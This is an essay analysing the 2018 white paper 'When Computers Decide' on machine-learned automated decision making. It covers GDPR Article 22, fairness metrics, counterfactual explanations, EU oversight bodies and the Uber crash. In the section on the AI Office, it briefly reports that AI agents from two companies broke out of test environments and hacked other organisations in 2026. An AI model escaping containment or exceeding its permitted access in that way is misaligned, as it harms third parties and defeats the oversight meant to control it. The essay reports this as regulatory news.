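# When Computers Decide: the 2018 ACM Europe and Informatics Europe report on automated decision making

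## The report, its authors and its definition of automated decision making

*When Computers Decide* (2018), by James Larus, Chris Hankin and colleagues, is a white paper about decisions that computers make using models learned from data, such as when to brake a car or whether to refuse a loan. Its subtitle is *European Recommendations on Machine-Learned Automated Decision Making*. In 20 pages, the authors introduce the technology, discuss its likely effects on law, work, ethics and education, and make ten recommendations to European policy makers. The ACM Europe Policy Committee (EUACM) and Informatics Europe produced the paper together. EUACM was then the European policy arm of the Association for Computing Machinery, an international society of computing researchers and professionals. Informatics Europe, an association of university departments and research laboratories in computing, then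 had over 120 member institutions in 30 countries.

ACM (2018) announced the paper in Brussels on 8 March 2018, eleven weeks before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply. The Science|Business network had already posted the foreword on 22 February, under the title *When computers decide* (2018). ACM addressed the recommendations to policy makers and industry. The University of Zurich's Digital Society Initiative, in *White Paper on automated decision making published*, also included the media and the public among the intended readers. The board of Informatics Europe, the ACM Europe Council and EUACM sponsored and endorsed the paper. ERCIM, a consortium of European research institutes in informatics and mathematics, endorsed it but was not a sponsor.

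An article in Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, was later blunter than the white paper about the motive, which included the profession's own interests. It argued that the technology industry's widespread disdain for regulation was mistaken in this case, because engaging with governments early could build public trust and "possibly avert the imposition of debilitating rules".

Larus was dean of computer and communication sciences at EPFL in Lausanne and, according to Informatics Europe, chaired its Ethics Working Group. Hankin, a professor of computing science at Imperial College London, chaired the ACM Europe Council. Six of their co-authors are also computer scientists: Silvia Crafa (Padua), Claude Kirchner (Inria, the French national research institute for computing), Bran Knowles (Lancaster), Andrew McGettrick (Strathclyde), Damian Andrew Tamburri (Jheronimus Academy of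 Data Science, in the Netherlands) and Hannes Werthner (TU Wien). Oliver Grau of Intel was the only author from industry. Siri Granum Carson, of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, and Markus Christen, of the University of Zurich, work on ethics.

That makes eleven authors, the same number as on the report's own list. Lancaster University's publication record lists the same eleven, and TU Wien Informatics gave the same count in *When Computers Decide* (2018). But the library catalogue of the Czech Academy of Sciences, which draws on the metadata aggregator OpenAIRE, adds a twelfth, Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar at Oxford. In the report itself, her name appears only in the bibliography, as first author of two papers on automated decisions and the GDPR. The printed list is the better evidence, and the extra name could be a metadata error or left over from an earlier draft.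 Her participation would matter a little, because none of the eleven specialises in data protection law and the foreword makes a mistake about that law.

The ten recommendations stand under six headings:

| Heading | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Technical | 1. Set standards and measures to make automated decision systems fair |
| Ethical | 2. Keep ethics central to development and use, through ethics committees and possibly a new European agency<br>3. Promote value-sensitive design, a method that studies the values of everyone a technology affects and builds them in from the start |
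| Legal | 4. Define who bears legal responsibility for the systems' use and effects |
| Economic | 5. Examine the economic consequences in full |
| Societal | 6. Oblige those who deploy the systems to tell users what data they collect and why<br>7. Spend much more public money on non-commercial research |
| Educational | 8. Teach all university students about machine learning<br>9. Add ethics and critical thinking to technical degrees<br>10. Improve the public's understanding |

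When Computers Decide explicitly calls for a legal mandate only in its sixth recommendation. In most of the others, it calls on someone, often unnamed, to "ensure", "promote" or "foster" something desirable, and none of them includes a date, budget or threshold. Three of the ten recommendations, including the fourth and fifth, depend on the proposed agency, which did not yet exist.

### From used cars to decisions

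Larus and colleagues concentrate on machine learning because they regard it as the technology underneath most products that people call artificial intelligence. They begin with used cars. Take a list of cars that dealers have already sold and plot each car's mileage against its price. Then draw the straight line that lies closest to the points. The line is a model, and it has the form

price = a + b × mileage.

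Fitting the model means finding the two numbers *a* and *b* that make the errors smallest, usually by minimising the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the real prices. Suppose *a* is 25,000 and *b* is −0.2. For a car that was not on the list and has done 30,000 miles, the model then predicts a price of 25,000 − 0.2 × 30,000 = 19,000.

The rule for how 30,000 miles affects a car's price came from the examples rather than from a person, and other examples would have produced a different rule. More elaborate models can fit a curve instead of a line and use make, type and engine size as inputs along with mileage. The most elaborate are deep neural networks, layered models with millions of adjustable numbers, compared with two in the car model. In supervised learning, the examples include the right answer, as in the car list. Unsupervised learning finds groupings in unlabelled data.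 In reinforcement learning, the method behind the champion Go programs, a system tries out moves over millions of games and adjusts itself according to the results.

To write an ordinary program, a developer tries to foresee every situation and writes a response to each. This is hard even in simple domains, as the number of bugs in ordinary software shows, and it has mostly failed for vision and speech, because people cannot spell out how they recognise a face. Learning from examples avoids this problem, but the resulting system can be harder to check. Developers can read an ordinary program and test it piece by piece, whereas they can test a deep network only as a whole, and reading its millions of numbers gives them little insight. Larus and colleagues show a slightly defaced stop sign that a person would recognise at once but that a learned system classified as a 45-mph speed limit sign.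 The opacity comes from size and complexity rather than from learning itself. Anyone can read the used-car model, in which each extra mile takes 0.2 off the price.

A predicted price becomes a decision only when someone or something acts on it. If a dealer looks at the figure of 19,000 and then haggles with the customer, a person makes the decision, but if a website sends out an offer of 19,000 without human review, the model's prediction determines the offer. In the report's example, one learned system recognises a stop sign and another stops the car. Any definition of automated decision making has to specify how much of the step from prediction to action a human must control before the decision no longer counts as automated.

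### The foreword's definition and Article 22

In the foreword, Larus and colleagues define automated decision making (ADM) as decision making "by purely technological means without human involvement". This is close to the official usage of the time. The Article 29 Working Party, the EU's independent advisory body on data protection, defined ADM as "the ability to make decisions by technological means without human involvement", according to *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*, a summary by the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The Working Party had adopted its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* in October 2017 and revised them a month before the white paper came out. Larus and colleagues probably borrowed the definition, but this is unproven because the white paper's bibliography does not list the guidelines. According to the IAPP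 summary, such decisions can be based on any type of data, which the foreword does not mention.

The foreword then cites Article 22(1) of the GDPR as giving individuals the right not to be subject to significant decisions that rest solely on automation. "As a consequence", the authors write, the paper considers applications "other than those based on personal information", with game-playing as the example. The authors seem to reason that European law has already dealt with automated decisions about people, so the paper can address the rest.

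Article 22 does not work like that. The GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), entitles people to be spared decisions that rest "solely on automated processing", if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics, counts as such processing. Paragraph 2 then lifts the restriction in three situations:

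- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the organisation that controls the data;
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

If an organisation relies on contract or consent, paragraph 3 requires it to offer at least human intervention, a chance for the person to give their view, and a way to contest the decision. Paragraph 4 sets tighter limits for sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin.

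The GDPR therefore permits many fully automated decisions about people, but on conditions whose practical meaning was far from settled in 2018. Other decisions fall outside Article 22 altogether, because their effects are too slight or because a human takes a real part in them. Policy makers needed advice on both. Even a flat prohibition would not have removed the need for advice, since somebody would still have to detect breaches and decide borderline cases.

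The exceptions may widen. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. In *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April 2026, the presidency of the Council of the EU kept the structure of a prohibition with limited exemptions. It also proposed clarifying that a company could call an automated decision "necessary" for a contract even where a human could have taken it. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, as the Council announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). A day later, Lexie White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026) that talks on a final text still had to wait for the European Parliament to settle its position.

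The authors did not keep to the foreword's limit. They discuss systems that advise judges on sentencing, an applicant whose income is too low for a loan, and the algorithm that selects items for a Facebook user's news feed. All three use personal information. The refused loan is the hardest to reconcile with that limit, because Recital 71 in the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of what Article 22 covers. The sixth recommendation, on disclosing privacy practices to users, would also have little purpose if the report left personal data aside. Perhaps the authors meant only that they would look at other applications as well. That reading fits the rest of the report much better, but it would mean that the words "as a consequence" serve no purpose.

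### Three cases

A program that plays Go fits the foreword's definition about as well as anything can. AlphaGo Zero, the Google DeepMind program that the foreword celebrates, chooses its moves without human review. The word "involvement" still needs some care, because when the earlier AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in 2016, a member of DeepMind's team placed its stones on the board, and nobody thought this made the moves partly his. But a game of Go affects no one's rights and uses no one's personal data, so the foreword's example gives policy makers nothing to act on.

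A judge who reads a computed risk score before passing sentence is not using ADM by the foreword's definition, because a human decides. The Working Party set a stricter test for human involvement. The law firm Allen & Overy explained in *WP29 draft guidelines on profiling and automated decision making under the GDPR* that the human must have both the authority and the competence to change the decision, and should consider all the available data. Privacy International (2017), a campaign group, welcomed the Working Party's warning that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". (Criminal courts come under a separate EU directive with a similar rule, so the test applies to the judge only by analogy.) A judge plainly has the authority, but competence is more doubtful if the model is opaque, since a judge who cannot see what produced the score has little basis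 for overruling it. Larus and colleagues worry about an opaque and possibly biased process helping to decide whether someone goes to prison, even though their definition excludes this case.

The lender who routinely accepts a score is the hardest of the three, and the EU's Court of Justice has since ruled on it in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It gave her the score and a broad outline of the method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said that its clients made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case saw a gap in the law. If only the lender "decides", the agency does not have to explain its scoring, and the lender cannot explain it because it does not have the information. The Court of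 Justice closed the gap by treating the production of the score as itself an automated decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, by the barristers' chambers Cloisters, notes that the weight of the score was particularly significant for the judgment, since a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

The Court thus considered how the score affected the outcome, regardless of who formally signed the refusal. What counts as "strongly" remains open, and organisations have a reason to understate the role of their tools. *When is a decision automated*, a legal study of such systems, reports that the British government defended an algorithm that sorted visa applications as "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". The Home Office agreed to stop using it in August 2020, before a court could hear the case.

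The judge and the lender differ in how often, and how freely, a human departs from the score. The foreword's definition misses that difference because it depends only on whether a human takes part at all. A company could therefore avoid a rule based on it by hiring a clerk to press "approve". Larus and colleagues could have drawn a better definition from their chapter on law, which sets out three criteria for automated systems (accountability, traceability and responsibility) and adds that these also suit "shared decision making" between humans and machines. That point takes up one sentence and appears in none of the ten recommendations.

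## Fairness, explanation and public understanding

### Opacity and testing

The developer of a deep network adjusts it on successive data sets until its predictions are accurate enough. No theory predicts how accurate the network will become or explains why the method suits some kinds of problems better than others. Larus and colleagues contrast the network's equations with those of science, which describe the physical world. A network's equations have no such obvious basis, so the only way to find out what the model will do with a case is to run it.

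This makes testing hard, because a tester can check a network only as a whole and cannot try every input. A model that takes thirty yes-or-no answers about a loan applicant has 2³⁰ possible inputs, more than a billion, and a model that takes a photograph has far more. Testers therefore try a sample and hope that the other cases behave similarly. But the defaced stop sign shows that two pictures that look much the same to a person can get quite different answers. Larus and colleagues add that an attacker can fool a system by changing an image in ways no person would notice.

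By late 2026 the best models were far more capable, but they still had a version of this weakness. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 136 families of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each model answered all 544 questions six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their chance of getting all four versions right four times each averaged 85.8%. When one of the twelve best models failed anywhere in a family, it usually failed on just one of the four questions and got the other three right every time. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, and testing them on the other three would have given little warning.

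Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning did little to reduce them. Going from low to high reasoning effort raised the strict score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3.1 points on vision questions. These rates do not apply to everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly. They also tested general-purpose models on unaltered pictures, so the results do not show how a car would read a defaced sign today.

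Progress on explaining networks is harder to judge. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain fully how trained networks compute their answers. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) announced a shift to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the newer tools, in which one model is trained to describe a network's internal activity in ordinary language and a second is trained to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. The training rewards good reconstruction and does not directly reward faithful description, although other methods supported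 the descriptions in the paper's case studies.

A plausible explanation can be worthless. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, took their title from an experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using standard statistics, found apparent signs of social emotion. They report that several popular methods for explaining networks produce plausible explanations of untrained networks, whose parameters are still random. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is much more hopeful and holds that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in very large models. If so, the white paper's statement that inexplicability is "fundamental" to deep networks was too strong. But a list of what each neuron responds to would still not explain to an applicant why a bank refused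 a loan.

### A standard of fairness

In their first recommendation, Larus and colleagues call for "means, measures and standards" to make automated decisions fair, with the public good as the main criterion. They do not define fairness. They describe algorithmic bias in one sentence, as unwanted or illegal bias that comes from the training data or process, and refer to seven principles that ACM published in 2017. Those principles (awareness, access and redress, accountability, explanation, data provenance, auditability, and validation and testing) are ways of finding and correcting unfairness once someone has decided what counts as unfair.

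That decision is harder than it looks. Suppose that 50 of 100 defendants in one group and 20 of 100 in another will reoffend. In each group, a risk score flags 80% of the future reoffenders, and 80% of the people it flags will reoffend.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Will not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 10 | 4 |
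| Share of flags that are correct | 40 of 50 = 80% | 16 of 20 = 80% |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 10 of 50 = 20% | 4 of 80 = 5% |

By the first two measures the score treats the groups alike. Yet someone in the first group who would never reoffend is four times as likely to get a false flag as a similar person in the second. Careless design has nothing to do with it. Write *p* for the share of a group that reoffends, *c* for the share of reoffenders whom the score catches, and *v* for the share of flags that are correct. Then

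share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged = *c* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

With *c* and *v* both at 0.8, the rate of false flags is 0.8 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.20 for the first group and 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.05 for the second. If *p* differs between the groups, then *c*, *v* and the rate of false flags cannot all be equal, unless the score identifies no reoffenders or produces no false flags. If a better score lowered the first group's rate of false flags to 5% and still identified the same 40 reoffenders, it would wrongly flag 2.5 people on average. About 94% of flags in the first group would then be correct, compared with 80% in the second, so a flag would no longer mean the same thing for both groups.

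Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), published a year before the white paper, responded to a dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use. Journalists had found that COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants far more often than white ones. Chouldechova showed that such a gap follows when a score's flags are equally reliable for two groups whose recorded rates of reoffending differ. (Those records can themselves be skewed, for example if the police arrest one group more readily.) A false flag does far more harm if it leads a court to impose a longer sentence than if it leads to an offer of help in finding work.

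A standard for such scores therefore has to specify which errors to equalise, and appealing to "the public good" does not settle that. A judge may want a flag to be equally reliable whoever the defendant is, while a defendant who would not have reoffended has more reason to care about the rate of false flags. Larus and colleagues wanted standards broad enough to survive changes in technology, which is a fair reason to leave the details to others, but they could still have told policy makers that someone would have to choose which errors to equalise.

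### Explaining a refused loan

*When Computers Decide* gives one worked example of an explanation, taken from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). A lender refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 and says that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change in a person's circumstances that would have changed the decision. The report presents it as part of research on "constructing models that are explicable". This is slightly wrong, because the model stays as opaque as before and the applicant learns only how its output depends on a few facts.

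The method turns training around. In training, a computer holds the examples fixed and adjusts the model's numbers. To find a counterfactual, it holds the model fixed and adjusts the example. If *x* is the applicant's real data, *f* the model and *y′* the score needed for approval, the computer looks for altered data *x′* that make the following sum as small as possible:

λ × (*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*).

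The first term penalizes missing the required score, and the second measures how far the altered applicant is from the real one. The computer raises the weight λ step by step until the score is close enough to the required one.

Which change the lender mentions then depends on the distance *d*. Suppose that a lender approves anyone whose income minus debt is at least £25,000, and that the applicant earns £30,000 and owes £20,000. The applicant is £15,000 short, and could qualify by earning £15,000 more or owing £15,000 less. The two changes are equal in pounds, but the raise is smaller in percentage terms, since it adds 50% to income while the repayment removes 75% of the debt. If *d* adds up the squares of the changes, the smallest change is a mixture of £7,500 more income and £7,500 less debt. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the amount that the quantity typically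 varies from person to person. If that is £10,000 for incomes and £5,000 for debts, the raise counts as 1.5 and the repayment as 3, so the lender would mention income. If debts typically vary by £20,000 instead, the repayment counts as only 0.75 and the lender would mention debt, even though the lending rule is the same.

Wachter and colleagues saw the same effect in a small network that they trained to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. One black student had a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. With a crude distance measure, the counterfactual gave this student an average of 5.3, which is above the usual American scale. The measure they preferred kept the grades the same but changed the exam score to 33.5 and the student's race to white. A counterfactual can therefore show that a model depends on race. But the explanations for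 white students never included race, although the same network had scored them, so an explanation that omits race is no evidence that the model didn't use it.

The explanation can also hide differences in how applicants are treated. Suppose the lender asks for a margin of £25,000 in some postcodes and only £20,000 in others. The applicant's explanation would still be true, but it would not show that the same person living elsewhere would have needed £10,000 more income instead of £15,000. Finding that pattern requires comparing many decisions, and Wachter and colleagues themselves think large-scale statistical analysis is the best tool for uncovering systematic bias. Their method also treats the inputs as independent, so an applicant who changes jobs to earn £15,000 more may find that the lender also counts years with the same employer.

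The defaced stop sign is also related to counterfactual explanations. Researchers who try to fool image classifiers search for the smallest change to a picture that changes its label, which Wachter and colleagues point out is a counterfactual "by a different name". The search can produce advice for a loan form with a few meaningful entries, but for a photograph it tends to produce tiny, scattered changes that no one can see or act on.

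### The right to an explanation

In 2018 it was disputed whether European law required any explanation of automated decisions. In March, Larus and colleagues wrote in the white paper that it was "not clear" that the GDPR did, citing an earlier paper by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi. *Regulating Automated Decision Making* (Larus and Hankin, 2018), a one-page article by two of the white paper's leading authors in the August issue of Communications of the ACM, stated without qualification that the GDPR "requires explanation of automated decisions involving people". The article gave no reason for the change, which may only have been loose summary in a short piece.

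The GDPR's wording supported those who doubted that it created a right to explanation. It mentions an "explanation" of a decision only in Recital 71, which is not legally binding, and Article 22 does not list one among its safeguards. Articles 13 to 15 do entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which Wachter and colleagues took to mean a general overview of the system, of the kind a privacy notice could provide. Other scholars thought such information could hardly be meaningful if it did not help people understand and challenge their own case.

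The EU's Court of Justice has since moved towards the second view. Under its 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, the duty to give meaningful information could fall on the credit agency that produced the score. That ruling did not settle what the agency must say, which the Court addressed in February 2025 in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien and Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, and that neither a formula nor a description of every step would be enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrets must show the disputed information to the data protection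 authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

The August sentence thus turned out to be closer to the law than the March one, at least for decisions under Article 22. On the Court's reading, Wachter and colleagues were mistaken about the right, but the Court's suggestion seems very similar to the kind of explanation they had proposed. It also has the same weaknesses; for example, a lender could satisfy it by naming income without mentioning debt.

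Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, adds a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that an organisation bases on output from most of the systems the Act lists as high-risk, including those that assess creditworthiness. A person who believes that such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand a clear account of "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and of the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be fully automated, so the right can apply when a bank employee makes the decision using a score from such a system. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Wachter and colleagues had wanted to go further. They called their explanations "unconditional" because they thought organisations should give them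 for every automated decision, whether or not it was favourable, significant or made with human involvement.

### Research, education and disclosure

Larus and colleagues also call for explanation research in their seventh recommendation, on public funding. They argue that society cannot properly debate machine learning if it depends mainly on industry for knowledge of it. The situation in 2026 partly supports them. Much of the prominent work on reading networks comes from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works, though the paper on dead salmons came mainly from a French public university. Google researchers produced *Humanity's First Exam*, tested Google's models alongside those of competitors and used a Google model to mark the answers. They have published 112 of the 544 questions and keep the rest private so that developers cannot train on them. This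 is sensible, but it means outsiders cannot check most of the exam.

The three recommendations on education rest on the observation that people expect computers to be nearly always right, as they are in bookkeeping. This expectation is dangerous with learned systems, which outperform humans at some tasks and "fail spectacularly" at others. The report therefore recommends teaching machine learning to students of every subject, since it will change their fields, and ethics and critical thinking to technical students. It also recommends an introduction in secondary schools. The results of Kelly and colleagues support the premise. Their human volunteers did best on questions about pictures and worst on mathematics and reasoning, while the models showed the reverse order. People who judge a system by what humans find easy will therefore often trust it on tasks it does badly. To inform adults who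 have left education, Larus and colleagues rely on the press, with computing professionals supplying the information. This is in tension with their complaint that Facebook's news feed filters out competing views.

The sixth recommendation is to disclose what data a system collects and why. Larus and colleagues argue for it on the grounds that people trade personal data for free services in an exchange they poorly understand, and that the advertising methods that use this data can also sway elections. The GDPR was about to require much of this disclosure for personal data, and it went further in one respect by also covering people whose data come from somebody else. Larus and colleagues refer to "users" and the "data provider", terms that may not cover OQ, the woman SCHUFA scored.

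Disclosure of this kind can tell people that a system exists and what data it uses, but it can do little about the decisions themselves. The lender in the worked example could truthfully state in plain words that it uses income and debt to assess applications. An applicant who read this would know nothing about the £25,000 margin, would have no way to challenge it, and could avoid it only by borrowing elsewhere. The white paper's chapter on society opens with the problem of airline pilots who spend so long watching automated controls that they cannot take over quickly in an emergency. Disclosure does not help with this problem either, because the pilots already know that the system is there.

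*Automated decision making and artificial intelligence* (2018), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, also called for transparency, including about how the machine had reached its result. It went further by asking for rights to object to automated decisions and contest them, sanctions for illegal practices and compensation for victims. However, *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) notes that cost, lack of time and ignorance of their rights keep people from going to court. It also cites a survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a platform's decision to remove content or suspend an account. Many had found no instructions for doing so, and some never got a reply.

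Disclosure would probably achieve more if it were aimed at people with the time and skill to use it. If lenders had to publish how often they wrongly refuse applicants from different groups, a regulator or a journalist could find the postcode rule that no single applicant can see. The sixth recommendation does not include publishing such figures. The first does not define fairness, so it gives no basis for choosing which figures to publish.

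## Ethical oversight, legal responsibility and a European agency

### Committees and designers

Larus and colleagues warn that it is dangerous to "outsource" ethical questions about ADM to expert committees, yet their second recommendation asks the EU and its member states to develop ethics committees, as in health and biology. The two positions are compatible if committees advise while the people who design a system remain responsible for making it ethical. The wording supports this reading, since they accept that committees "have an important role to play" but give them no task beyond advice. They were also addressing their own profession. According to TU Wien Informatics, the working group behind the paper grew out of the idea that scientists must not hand such questions to others.

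The paper's one example of such a committee is the ethics commission on automated driving that Germany's transport ministry appointed in 2016. The commission, led by a former constitutional judge, published 20 rules in June 2017. Larus and colleagues write that it did not give "hard guidance". Yet its ninth rule forbids choosing between people by age when a crash is unavoidable. This bears directly on a dilemma they pose twice, in which a self-driving car must either hit an old pedestrian or crash into oncoming traffic and risk the lives of its younger passengers.

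If an engineer disagrees with that rule, the white paper does not specify whether a committee's advice binds designers, who would notice a breach, or what would happen next. The executive summary also warns against outsourcing ethics "to industry", where most of the designers work. Unless someone outside the company can check the designers' work, placing a duty on them means trusting their employers.

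The third recommendation offers designers a method, value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and others developed. It combines three kinds of investigation. Take a company that is building a driverless taxi:

- In the conceptual investigation, the designers work out whom the taxi affects and which values are at stake. Passengers are direct stakeholders. Pedestrians are indirect stakeholders, because the taxi affects them although they do not use it.
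- In the empirical investigation, the designers interview and observe these people. They might find that pedestrians look for eye contact with a driver before they cross.
- In the technical investigation, the designers examine how the taxi's features help or hinder those values. They might add a light that signals when the taxi is giving way, and then return to the crossing to see whether pedestrians understand it.

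The method can reveal a conflict of values without resolving it. Larus and colleagues mention early experiments in which many people did not want to use a car that could kill them to save others. Pedestrians would presumably prefer such a car, but only passengers pay the company for rides. The third recommendation also leans toward passengers, since it calls for designers to build in social values and "the ethical priorities of technology users", and pedestrians are not users. It calls only for universities to teach the method, so companies would not have to apply it.

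### An agency with undefined powers

The report's second, fourth and fifth recommendations assign tasks to a new European agency. Under the second, the agency "could oversee the development and deployment" of machine-learned ADM throughout Europe to protect the public interest. Under the fourth, it would lead a debate on legal responsibility and recommend legislation. Under the fifth, it would first invite comments on economic questions, with the aim of issuing guidelines and regulations. Its permanent agenda would be to foster the responsible use of ADM and minimise the disruption to individuals and nations.

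"Oversee" could mean anything from publishing an annual survey to inspecting code and banning products. Larus and colleagues have the agency recommending laws in one place and issuing regulations in another, although EU agencies usually leave general rules to the Commission or the legislature. They do not say who would fund the agency, who would appoint its head, or what would protect it from governments and companies. They also want it to foster the technology and guard the public against it, and these aims can conflict. The United States broke up its Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

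A year earlier, the European Parliament had asked for something more modest. Its resolution of 16 February, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), asked the Commission to consider an agency for robotics and artificial intelligence that would give public authorities technical, ethical and regulatory expertise. The agency would monitor robotics, identify good practice and recommend regulation, and it might also run a register of advanced robots. Parliament did not propose that it oversee all development, but specified "a proper budget" and a staff of regulators and outside experts. The Commission could refuse if it gave reasons, as EU Reporter noted in *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017).

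The EU set up the European AI Office inside one of the European Commission's own departments, the directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology, instead of creating a separate agency (European Commission, 2024). On its web page *European AI Office*, the Commission describes the office's two purposes as supporting the development and adoption of trustworthy AI and protecting people against risks, much like the double agenda in the white paper.

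Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents from the developers of the most advanced models, evaluate those models and request access to them, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

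It has barely begun to use these powers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by 6 December the Commission had sent both companies requests for information and was preparing formal investigations. The Office has few staff for the task. Stan put the evaluation unit at 36 people, while Agence Europe, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, cited a Commission figure of more than 40 in the safety unit, out of over 140 in the whole Office.

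National authorities are responsible for much of the remaining work. The AI Act requires each member state to designate them, and many states missed the August 2025 deadline. They can examine a high-risk system's documentation and order its maker to correct or withdraw the system. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, separately from the pending GDPR amendments. It widened the AI Office's role but kept several exceptions. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, by the civil-society project CADE, lists these exceptions, which include financial institutions, the administration of justice and products under certain safety laws.

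Most of the white paper's examples fall outside the AI Office's exclusive control. National authorities supervise a bank's loan model and a tool that advises judges, and driverless cars come mainly under vehicle-safety law. The Office does supervise Facebook's news feed, because the Omnibus gave the Office authority over AI in very large online platforms, but the AI Act does not list news feeds as high-risk. The Omnibus also postponed many duties on high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, as the law firm Orrick explains in *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

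There was a reasonable case for using the Commission rather than an independent agency. An agency would have needed its own founding law, EU case law limits the discretion of such agencies, and the Commission already had long experience of fining large companies. The drawback is that the Commission is trying to spread AI through the European economy while also deciding when to punish the companies that build it. When Computers Decide called for a guardian of the public interest but did not discuss this choice.

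### Three conditions and a fatal crash

Larus and colleagues set three conditions for complex systems that decide without human involvement:

- **Accountability:** the creators, manufacturers, operators, maintainers and users must each answer for the "relevant aspects of the process".
- **Traceability:** the system must be able to show, by itself and with evidence, why it rejected several other possible decisions in favour of the one it chose.
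- **Responsibility:** the system and all the people listed under accountability must be socially and legally responsible for its decisions.

On 18 March 2018, ten days after ACM announced the paper, an Uber test car driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change it disregarded her earlier movements, so it failed to predict her path. The car was not fully driverless, because a safety driver sat behind the wheel, looking at a phone, but the case still tests all three conditions.

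Accountability spreads widely here. Uber's engineers designed the software, its managers decided how to supervise the safety drivers, and the driver looked away. An obvious objection is that "relevant aspects" does not specify who answers for which failure, so each party can blame another. Larus and colleagues could reply that no general principle can allocate blame in every industry, and that a long list at least prevents a company from ending the inquiry at the driver. The investigators did look further, and criticised both Uber's safety management and Arizona's oversight, though regulators are not on the white paper's list. Prosecutors, however, found no basis for charging Uber, while the driver, whose position had been much like that of the white paper's airline pilots, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

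Traceability seems to demand the impossible, because the authors regard inexplicability as "fundamental" to deep networks. Taken strictly, the condition would keep such networks out of any car without a driver. The best reply is that a rationale need not explain the whole network. Suppose that a network estimates the probability that an object is a pedestrian, and that ordinary software then chooses an action. The software counts hitting a pedestrian as a cost of 1,000 and braking hard as a cost of 1, because another car might run into the back. If the network puts the probability at 0.05%, driving on has an expected cost of

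0.0005 × 1,000 = 0.5,

which is less than 1, so the car drives on. A log of these numbers shows exactly why the software rejected braking.

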